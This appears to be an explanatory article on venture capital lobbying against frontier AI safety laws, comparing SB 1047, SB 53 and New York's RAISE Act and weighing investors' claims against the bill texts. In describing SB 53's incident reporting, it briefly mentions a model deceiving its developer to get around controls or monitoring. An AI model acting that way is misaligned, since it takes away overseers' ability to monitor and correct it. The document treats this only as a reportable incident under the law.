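# Venture capital lobbying against AI safety laws and the case for industry self-regulation

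## What do frontier AI safety bills require, and what is self-regulation?

A frontier AI bill places safety duties on the companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence models. Three have mattered most in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047. A year later he signed a narrower successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then replaced it in March 2026 by signing an amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

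Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, have campaigned against such bills since 2024, led by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator backed the lobbying against the New York bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). One alternative to such laws is self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and police their own safety rules, alone or through an industry body. a16z also wants Congress to pass a federal AI law, but it disagrees with the state bills' sponsors about what such a law should contain.

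### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. This definition works poorly in a statute because a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, and sometimes not for months afterwards. Legislators therefore use the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy. A compute threshold is the amount above which a law applies. All three bills set it at 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions, multiplications and the like. The smallest computing cluster that SB 1047 would have regulated, which performs 10^20 operations a second, would need about twelve days at full theoretical speed to reach that threshold.

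SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and its instructions to the department describe a good threshold. Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply to them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria because companies plan and budget large training runs in advance, but less well on the third because the exact figure is in the developer's records and outsiders mostly have to estimate it.

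A more basic problem is that compute thresholds measure the effort put into training a model, not how dangerous it is. They could miss a dangerous model trained with a better method and cover a harmless one trained inefficiently. The California Legislature partly acknowledged this in SB 53's opening findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

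Each bill also has a financial test, and the choice of test matters a good deal for startups. SB 1047 applied to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on a startup with little revenue that raised enough money to spend $150 million training a model above the compute threshold. SB 53 requires the same startup to publish a short report on the model, report serious incidents, make honest statements about risk and protect whistleblowers, but does not subject it to the law's civil penalties.

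### What the three bills require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute does not include this date, which comes from the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other provisions below come from the final bill texts.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California, in force) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
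| Who owes duties | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train; also those who fine-tune such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million | Same tests as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's universities |
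| What they must write or publish | Safety and security protocol before training starts, with a redacted public copy; yearly compliance statement to the Attorney General | Large developers: a public safety framework and regular summaries of internal-use risks to the state. All: a transparency report with each new model | Same documents as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, renewed every two years |
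| Incident reporting | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Audits | Yearly, by an independent auditor, from 2026 | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors and unpaid advisers | Yes, for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the Act |
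| Maximum civil penalty for developers' safety violations | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations; only where a violation does harm or poses an imminent threat | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |
| Date of effect | Never; audits and the main penalties would have started on January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

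The two California bills differ most in their standard of conduct. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, to build in the ability to shut a model down fully, and to keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. A court could have held that a company failed to take reasonable care even though it followed its own protocol exactly.

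SB 53 has no such ban. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level. The law lists ten topics the framework must address, including security for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) and the use of outside evaluators. The developer largely chooses what to promise on each topic, so one that sets itself an undemanding rule and keeps it has obeyed that part of the law. An analysis for the California Legislature described the approach as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

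SB 53 also sets a higher threshold for reporting incidents than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires this only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. Developers must still report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. "Catastrophe" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

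New York similarly weakened its requirements within a single law. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B* (2025), the version the legislature passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the amended law "closely tracks" California's. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave the new office power to write further reporting rules.

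For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, SB 1047's percentage penalties come to $10 million and $30 million, the same sums as in New York's original bill. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as a "large" developer and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. But SB 53's fines are easier to incur, because California can now fine a large developer for failing to publish a document, while SB 1047's percentage penalty required harm or an imminent threat.

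### From self-regulation to licensing

Between leaving companies alone and making them ask permission there is a good deal of room, and most real arrangements sit somewhere in it.

The loosest form of self-regulation is a safety framework that a company adopts voluntarily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one in 2023 called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Unless a law says otherwise, a company writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied and can change the text whenever it likes.

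Companies also make voluntary commitments to governments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. No regulator or court can enforce a public promise like this as a duty in its own right, so a company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, presented the bill as a way to codify commitments the large companies had already made. That description fits the bill's testing and written protocol requirements better than its liability provisions.

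Industry standards can also carry legal weight. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on such standards. Technical committees that include companies draft them in detail, and a developer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement of the Act. Public authorities still set the goals and can penalise those who miss them.

Under statutory duties, the state decides what companies must do. SB 53 is a mixed example, because the state enforces rules that the company has mostly written. The California Legislature justified the law by finding that, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, treats the laboratories' voluntary commitments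 as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. SB 53 complicates that description, because a large developer that departs from its published framework now breaks the law.

In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes proposed two bills, neither of which is law, that would move the RAISE Act further from self-regulation. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require a yearly check by an outside verifier, who would need state accreditation from 2029. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026) would have the state set minimum standards for what a framework contains, so that a company could no longer comply by following a weak rule it wrote itself.

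Licensing is the strictest arrangement, because a developer may not sell its product until a regulator agrees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medical devices that use AI in this way. It had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025, Rost notes, and it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. None of the three frontier AI bills goes that far. SB 1047 left the decision about release to the developer, subject to penalties if it judged badly. The amended RAISE Act comes closest in form, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement identifies the company, its main owners and a contact person, and the Act gives the office no safety test to apply beforehand, so the requirement is closer to business registration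 than to licensing.

### Development rules, use rules and preemption

A development rule imposes a legal duty on those who build a model before any harm has occurred, such as SB 53's requirement to publish and follow a safety framework. A use rule imposes penalties or requires compensation for harmful conduct carried out with AI, whoever built the model. Most use rules are old laws that never mention AI, such as fraud statutes. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a16z's Matt Perault (2025) illustrates the contrast with a hammer: the law punishes the person who hurts someone with it and has no separate regime for how manufacturers make hammers.

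The distinction is less clear than the hammer example suggests. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before any harm occurred, but it tied its main penalty to harm or an imminent threat. It still counts as a development rule because the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance before anyone was hurt.

The same distinction shapes the debate over whether federal or state government should make the rules. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can do this by statute, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that a draft bill would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Whether the executive branch can preempt state laws alone is disputed. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends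 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but it overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. a16z wants Congress to take the lead on model development and the states to keep their power over harmful use.

Both sides accept that fraud committed with AI is fraud. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* says this almost verbatim, and the state bills add to existing law without replacing it. The two sides disagree about duties owed before harm occurs. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development "a bank shot" and argues that a legislature that wants less fraud should prosecute fraudsters, not make everyone who builds a tool assess how a fraudster might someday misuse it. Supporters of the RAISE Act, in a statement from the New York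 State Senate, compare its duties to the safeguards people would expect of any company working on a potentially dangerous product. They have in mind harms on the scale of a biological attack, where prosecution would come too late for the victims.

The two sides overlap even on duties that apply before any harm occurs. The a16z roadmap suggests that developers of the more powerful base models disclose who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages and formats it handles, and its terms of use. This is close to the short transparency report that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer. The roadmap would also have a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities. But its disclosure list omits SB 53's additional requirements for large developers, which must write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of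 their catastrophic risk assessments.

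## Which investors oppose the bills, and what do they stand to gain?

Venture capital firms invest mostly other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families put capital into a fund as its limited partners, and the firm's own partners choose the startups. A fund typically runs for ten years or more, because a startup can take that long to go public or find a buyer. The firm usually charges a yearly fee of about 2% of the capital and keeps about 20% of the profit. a16z raises some of the largest venture capital funds. *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026) announced in August that the firm's fifth fund for fast-growing companies had reached $8.5 billion.

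### Why the largest success matters most

Most startups return little or nothing to their investors, so a fund's profit depends on a few very large successes. Suppose a hypothetical fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups, $100 million in all. If twelve return nothing, seven return $10 million each, and one returns $250 million, the fund gets back $320 million, 78% of it from a single company.

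Suppose a new law cuts the value of the seven modest successes by 20%. The fund loses $14 million, and the partners' share of the profit falls from $44 million to $41.2 million. If the law instead cuts the value of the one big success by 20%, the fund loses $50 million and the partners' share falls to $34 million. Halving the value of all seven modest successes would cost the fund $35 million, which is still less than the loss from a 20% cut to the big one.

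Venture investors still have a financial reason to care about small companies. When the fund buys its stakes, nobody knows which of its 20 companies will be the big success. A law that raised that company's chance of failing early by ten percentage points would cost the fund $25 million on average, more than it would lose from the 20% cut to all seven modest successes.

The revenue tests in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act spare a startup the heaviest duties in those laws until it has become a big success. A $1 million fine hardly matters to a company of that size. A rule that could keep a new model off the market, such as the one in SB 1047 or in New York's original bill, could cost the company's shareholders far more. Investors also have reason to worry that legislators will add to a modest law once it passes. The two bills Senator Gounardes proposed in May 2026 would add a good deal to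 New York's law.

### Who has opposed the bills

a16z is the largest of the opponents. It managed $90 billion at the start of 2026, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*, and the $15 billion it raised in 2025 came to more than 18% of all US venture capital allocated that year, Converge Digest reported. Both a16z and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate removed, according to Fortune (2025).

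a16z has also been less willing to bargain than some much larger companies. Microsoft and Amazon have told legislators that they could compromise on a federal AI standard, Birnbaum and Seddiq report from unnamed sources, while a16z has rejected proposals that would place significant new rules on AI development. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer, told them that big companies can make such trade-offs because they have lawyers and compliance budgets, and that a few people in a garage can't.

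Y Combinator, which joined a16z in backing lobbying against New York's bill, takes small stakes in large batches of very young startups. Hardly any of these companies will train a frontier model soon, so Y Combinator has less direct interest in the bills than a16z does, unless one of its startups becomes a large developer or lawmakers extend the rules to smaller firms.

Two well-known investors have taken part mainly as donors. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the venture firm 8VC, has given to Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Ron Conway, who has backed young technology companies since the 1990s, was among the group's early supporters, along with a16z and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg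 Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025). The group says it opposes unnecessary regulation and a "patchwork" of state rules. A donation shows broad agreement with that aim, but not Lonsdale's or Conway's view of any particular bill.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, has a wider agenda. Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, reports that in late 2025 the association was working on visa fees for skilled workers, easier rules for raising funds, research grants for small businesses and cryptocurrency law. The American Innovators Network focuses much more on AI. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that a16z helped set up the network, which spent more than $350,000 opposing AI safety legislation in New York alone.

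The groups that a16z funds don't always agree. In 2026 an affiliate of Leading the Future publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, a bill similar to the RAISE Act, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to a16z, quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg's suggestion that the firm was hedging its bets. But the two organisations each have several donors and may simply have reached different views.

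David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as the White House's AI director while policymakers were deciding how to regulate AI. He sold some prominent holdings, but filings showed that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

### What the lobbying filings show

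Organisations that lobby the US federal government must report their spending to Congress every quarter. a16z first registered in 2023 and spent $950,000 that year. Its total rose to about $1.8 million in 2024 and $3.53 million in 2025. No other venture firm spends nearly as much. According to a TechCrunch count reported by The American Bazaar, a16z had reported $1.49 million for the year by August 2025, while the NVCA, which represents the whole industry, had reported $1.40 million. The count also listed $500,000 for the venture firm General Catalyst and $120,000 for Sequoia Capital.

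Technology companies are a tougher comparison. The figures below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Birnbaum and Seddiq, the Revolving Door Project, and two 2026 Axios reports, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

| Federal lobbying | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million |
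| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.4 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10 million | $2.9 million |
| a16z | $3.53 million | $0.66 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $1 million |

a16z's spending peaked at $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported. By early 2026 it had returned almost exactly to its level of a year before, $650,000, while Anthropic's had more than quadrupled. The developers have kept increasing theirs. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1.2 million. In the third quarter those two and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

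These totals overstate what a16z spends on AI, because the same filings cover cryptocurrency, banking, tax and defence. Raab Government Strategies, a lobbying firm that a16z hired in June 2026, registered to work only on a cryptocurrency bill (*Lobbying Registration*, 2026). The Revolving Door Project also lists $385,000 in payments to five outside firms in the first quarter of 2026. Adding these fees to the totals would probably count them twice, because a company with its own lobbyists normally includes such fees in its total.

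Federal filings also omit state lobbying, although state legislators wrote the frontier AI bills. The sums are small. According to the Revolving Door Project, a16z paid one California firm $129,750 over 2023 and 2024 to lobby against SB 1047, and has paid the same firm $360,000 since 2025 to work on SB 53 and several other AI bills. It paid a New York firm $50,000 to lobby on the RAISE Act.

The totals also don't measure access to officials. White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call a16z's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, about AI before they call anyone else outside government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. The totals also exclude election spending, which is much larger. By May 2026, a16z and its two founders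 had put more than $115 million into federal politics, The Latin Times reported, citing the New York Times.

### Does a16z speak for Little Tech?

Little Tech is a16z's name for startups, as opposed to large technology companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, a16z's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), wrote that the firm's political efforts are "entirely focused" on defending startups. They warned that large companies seek regulatory capture by shaping rules to keep new competitors out.

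Most of a16z's holdings fit the description by number, but not by value. The Revolving Door Project counts more than 142 AI companies in the portfolio, and many are small or were until recently, such as the coding tool Cursor and the model-ranking site LM Arena. But a16z also holds stakes in OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all of which develop frontier models, and in SpaceX, which George and Raghuram now describe as partly an AI company. It also owns part of Databricks, a large data and AI business, and the weapons maker Anduril. Birnbaum and Seddiq cite figures from the research firm PitchBook showing that a16z has invested in ten of the world's 15 most valuable venture-backed private companies. Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board.

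The frontier AI bills affect these two groups of holdings very differently. OpenAI is well above SB 53's revenue threshold, while a startup that builds an app on someone else's model has no obligations under the law. Other AI bills do reach a16z's smaller companies. Johnston (2026) surveys 18 of the firm's investments in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a hostile report for the watchdog group the Midas Project. The list includes companion chatbots and a site that hosted deepfake models. Laws on child safety or faked images could hurt such businesses badly, and a16z's California lobbyists opposed a bill on AI products for children. So a16z can fairly say it has small companies to protect from AI legislation, but this is a weak explanation for its campaign against bills aimed at frontier developers.

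The most specific evidence comes from New York. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, asked a16z how the bill should define small, medium and large developers. According to Birnbaum and Seddiq, a16z suggested that "small" should include any company earning up to $50 billion a year from AI products. The amended law sets the threshold at $500 million in revenue from all sources. A $50 billion exemption would have covered OpenAI, and a firm worried only about startups could have asked for a much smaller one.

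Critics add that a16z has not lobbied for antitrust action against the largest technology companies. This is weaker evidence, because startup investors often get their money back when a large company buys the startup, and strict merger rules would block some of those sales. A startup investor therefore has reason to oppose those rules, whether or not doing so helps competition.

The value of their OpenAI stake doesn't explain why a16z's founders stayed publicly silent in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had OpenAI limit the release of another. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, contrasts this silence with their earlier attacks on the Biden administration for supposedly planning such restrictions, and concludes that they cared about access to power all along. They may, however, have objected in private.

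### Long-lived funds and safe products

Andreessen and Horowitz say they are in politics "for the long haul", and one can reasonably argue that patient investors want safe products. A fund that can't sell its shares for years loses money if the company harms its customers in the meantime. An investor with stakes in more than a hundred AI companies has another reason to be careful, because a disaster at one laboratory could turn the public and legislators against all of them. In this respect, a16z has more to lose from an accident at OpenAI than an investor whose only AI investment is OpenAI.

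The argument works much better for ordinary product failures than for catastrophes, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose the big success in the invented fund has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $10 billion of damage to other people. The fund's expected loss is $2.5 million, or 1% of its $250 million stake, while the public's is $100 million. If avoiding the risk requires a delay costing the fund $10 million, its partners are better off taking the risk, however long the fund lasts. Fear of a backlash against the rest of the portfolio would narrow the gap. Liability law would too, but only up to the amount the company is able to pay.

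### A dissenter from inside the firm

John O'Farrell joined a16z in 2010 as the first general partner its founders hired. In June 2026, by then a former partner, he argued in the New York Times that the firm and its allies had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent a serious debate about governing AI (O'Farrell, 2026, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*). He traced the method to the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily in 2024 to defeat candidates who favoured regulation. He believed Leading the Future campaigned against Bores to frighten other legislators, and noted that its advertisements hardly mentioned AI.

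The news site Futurism presented O'Farrell's departure as a resignation in protest. In the headline of Wilkins's article, *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm*, it described him as leaving in horror at his colleagues' conduct. But O'Farrell gives neither a date nor a reason for his departure, and he calls several of the people he criticises friends.

He also does not endorse the RAISE Act or any other bill. He accepts that bad regulation could hold the technology back and that politicians have sometimes handled technology ineptly. He objects to the political spending on both sides, including the money that a pro-regulation group backed by Anthropic executives spent to support Bores. He wants the industry to pay for courses to educate officials and the public about AI, and for policy institutes that work on job losses and safety. He discloses that he may himself fund efforts to expose the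 AI lobby. His essay is good evidence that people who know a16z well disagree about its methods, but it provides little evidence about whether investors would accept safety duties on developers.

The low lobbying totals of other venture firms are harder to interpret. Sequoia may support the bills, oppose them quietly, or be content to let a16z pay for a campaign that benefits every investor in AI.

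### What an interest proves

a16z's founders have been open about what they stand to lose. When they endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, they said "the future of our business" was "literally at stake", according to Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. That is a reason to check their arguments, and it does not refute them. The case for punishing misuse instead of regulating development would be exactly as strong if a law professor with no shares had made it.

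An investor's financial interest matters most when the audience can't easily check a claim. Anyone can read SB 53 to see which companies it exempts, but outsiders would find it much harder to check what compliance would cost a private company or whether its founders would leave California. An investor's estimates on those points need support from someone with less to gain. Investors also choose which examples to cite, so it helps to ask which ones they left out.

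Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny. It already publishes a safety framework, so a law requiring every large developer to have one would require little new work from it and would bind competitors that might otherwise do less. Its lobbyists also work on military purchasing and on export controls, which can hold back foreign rivals, so its lobbying total, like a16z's, covers more than AI safety rules. But the duties would also apply to Anthropic, and people usually have more reason to believe a company that asks for a burden on itself, though less so when it already carries most of that burden.

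Donors to safety groups generally expect no financial return, but they have interests too. According to Legis1, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to a large funder of AI safety work, filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to a lobbying firm. The filings don't state which issues the money was for. A funder that has spent years on AI risk has staked its reputation on the danger being serious, and the people it pays may owe their jobs to that belief. Bores's dealings with a16z are the best evidence against the firm's Little Tech claim, but when he discussed them with reporters, he was running for Congress and a16z was funding the campaign against him.

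Supporters of regulation can also make inaccurate claims. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But executives at Anthropic, one of the three companies whose lobbying the Project's article had just added up, were helping to fund a political group that supports regulation.

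## How was California's SB 1047 fought and vetoed in 2024?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, five months after he published an outline and asked for comments. He and the legislature's committees then revised it repeatedly, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions. Some of the opponents' claims were accurate for one version but not the next, so each has to be checked against the version current when it was made.

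### The campaign begins

Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that the bill passed the Senate that spring without major resistance. Organised opposition became much more visible in June, when the bill was before the Assembly. Y Combinator arranged a letter from startup founders, and its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, told Politico that the letter had "bubbled up" from them in less than 48 hours. The founders may have been sincerely alarmed, but that gave them little time to study a long bill. Lowe called the letter the voice of "Little Tech". About half of the companies Y Combinator supports were working on AI.

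a16z launched a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would let China take the lead in AI and offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm also argued its case on podcasts and social media, and paid a California lobbying firm to work against the bill.

On July 1, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in an open letter. He accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions" and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal, although he had first approached Y Combinator in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 with a 14-page letter in which its chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, denied that the firm was fearmongering and set out its legal objections, citing the bill's July 3 text.

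Other critics joined in August. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that speaks for startups and normally works on federal policy, wrote to Wiener on August 6. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist and founder of the startup World Labs, argued in an op-ed that the bill would harm the American AI industry. Polls commissioned by supporters found large majorities for the bill, while polling commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found more voters against it than for it. The pollsters described the bill very differently, and few voters knew much about it beforehand, so the results mostly show how people reacted to each description.

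### Could founders have gone to jail?

The founders falsely claimed in their letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The bill's July 3 text required a senior officer of each covered developer to certify its compliance every year, under penalty of perjury, and to include an assessment of the harms the model might reasonably cause. But perjury means stating something one knows to be untrue, so an officer who honestly overlooked a danger would not have committed it. The April draft went further and treated a developer who had made a good-faith error about a model's safety as compliant, provided it reported the error promptly and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

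a16z had made a narrower claim, that the bill would impose "civil and in some cases criminal liability" on startups and their founders. It was true that an officer who lied on the certificate could have faced prosecution. Ramaswamy added that the certificate called for judgments about vague quantities, such as the "magnitude" of possible harms. Officers would fear prosecution for leaving something out, he argued, and their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. That is a reasonable prediction about how lawyers behave, and he could point to research on financial disclosures that found something similar. It doesn't make an honest mistake a crime.

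Ramaswamy also objected that developers would have to swear to their products' risks before releasing them. That was true of the April draft, which could have required a developer seeking an exemption from most of the duties to certify a model's safety before training it. But the July text he cited set the first deadline at 30 days after release.

### Did the bill cover startups?

Startups had good reason to worry about the spring drafts. The California Legislature's April 8 text had no cost threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. Training methods improve every year, so a small company might have matched that performance a few years later on a modest budget.

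Wiener then added the requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, described this in July as the key figure for businesses. Another firm, Orrick (2024), read the word "developer" as covering only those who trained such a model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of compute. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.)

The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of training a single model. Andreessen Horowitz called it "largely meaningless" because many AI startups had raised more than that, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one training run. Wiener wrote that startups weren't covered, which was true of nearly all of them, but a startup that did spend that much on training one model would have owed the same duties as Google.

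Ramaswamy also falsely claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. He relied on the bill's broad definition of a "covered model derivative", which included any altered copy. But the duties fell on developers, and a company that adapted someone else's model counted as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it.

He also misapplied that fine-tuning threshold. He wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded it, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But his figures were for the compute used to train those models originally, which fell under the 10^26 threshold instead. Wiener had written a month earlier that no publicly released model had reached the 10^26 threshold.

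a16z was right that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. At a price where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, which was more than almost any startup would have spent on adapting a model. If compute became ten times cheaper, the same work would cost $3 million, and many startups could afford it. a16z compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now catch a smartphone. The comparison works for fine-tuning, but not for models trained from scratch, because the $100 million test would still have exempted cheap ones.

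The same distinction applies to a16z's complaint about the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that could have changed the compute thresholds from 2027. The division couldn't have extended the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch, because it had no power to change that figure. But it could have set the fine-tuning threshold at any level, which was a real weakness that a16z had found in the bill.

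### Would the bill have banned open models?

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The founders warned that the bill "could function as a de facto ban" on such open-source development. They were worried partly because it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible once copies are running on other people's computers. Opponents called this requirement a "kill switch".

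The April draft defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every machine in the possession of "a person". It didn't say that this person had to be the developer, so the founders had reason to worry that the definition covered downloaded copies.

The July text was better, though less clear than Wiener claimed. He wrote that the shutdown rule applied only to models the developer controlled. Ramaswamy replied that the words "controlled by a developer" limited the rule for derivatives but not for covered models. Ramaswamy was right about the grammar, but the bill defined a derivative to include "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, and the rule did not apply to it. The bill's final text removed the doubt by adding "controlled by a developer" to the clause on covered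 models as well.

None of the April, July and final texts banned open release, but the safety duties would have affected open developers more than closed ones. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. A company that publishes its weights can't monitor users or cut them off, as a closed developer can, and others may remove the safeguards it trained into the model. If testing had shown that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer might have had no lawful way to publish the weights. Most open models would not have faced this obstacle, because they fell below the thresholds or weren't that dangerous.

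### Would developers have answered for any misuse?

In a June letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition of the bill's opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee, before training a model, that nobody could misuse it for harmful purposes. They based this claim on the bill's "limited duty exemption". An earlier version of the exemption, in the April draft, spared developers most of the bill's duties if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability. Only developers who wanted the exemption had to meet this demanding standard, and others could train a model under a safety protocol. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption in June, and the July text no longer contained it.

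The bill's July text required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and stated that this did not mean certainty. Critical harm didn't include ordinary fraud or harassment, or harm from information publicly available elsewhere. The claim that developers would be held responsible for any misuse was therefore false. But a16z's complaint about the wording was fair, because the bill never explained what "reasonable assurance" did mean.

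Wiener was also mistaken when he told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. The July text, like the wording it replaced, allowed civil penalties for any violation from 2026 onwards, whether or not it had done harm. Only the most drastic remedies, such as deleting a model, required harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic (2024) objected to the civil penalties in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23.

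The two sides also disagreed about how much new liability the bill would create. Wiener pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence. Ramaswamy answered that contracts between developers and users usually limit such claims, and cited a California case on purely economic losses. That case would be little help to a developer sued by the victims of a biological attack, who would have suffered physical injury and never signed a contract. Still, a16z was right that the bill went beyond existing law, since it would have added audits, mandatory protocols and penalties payable to the state.

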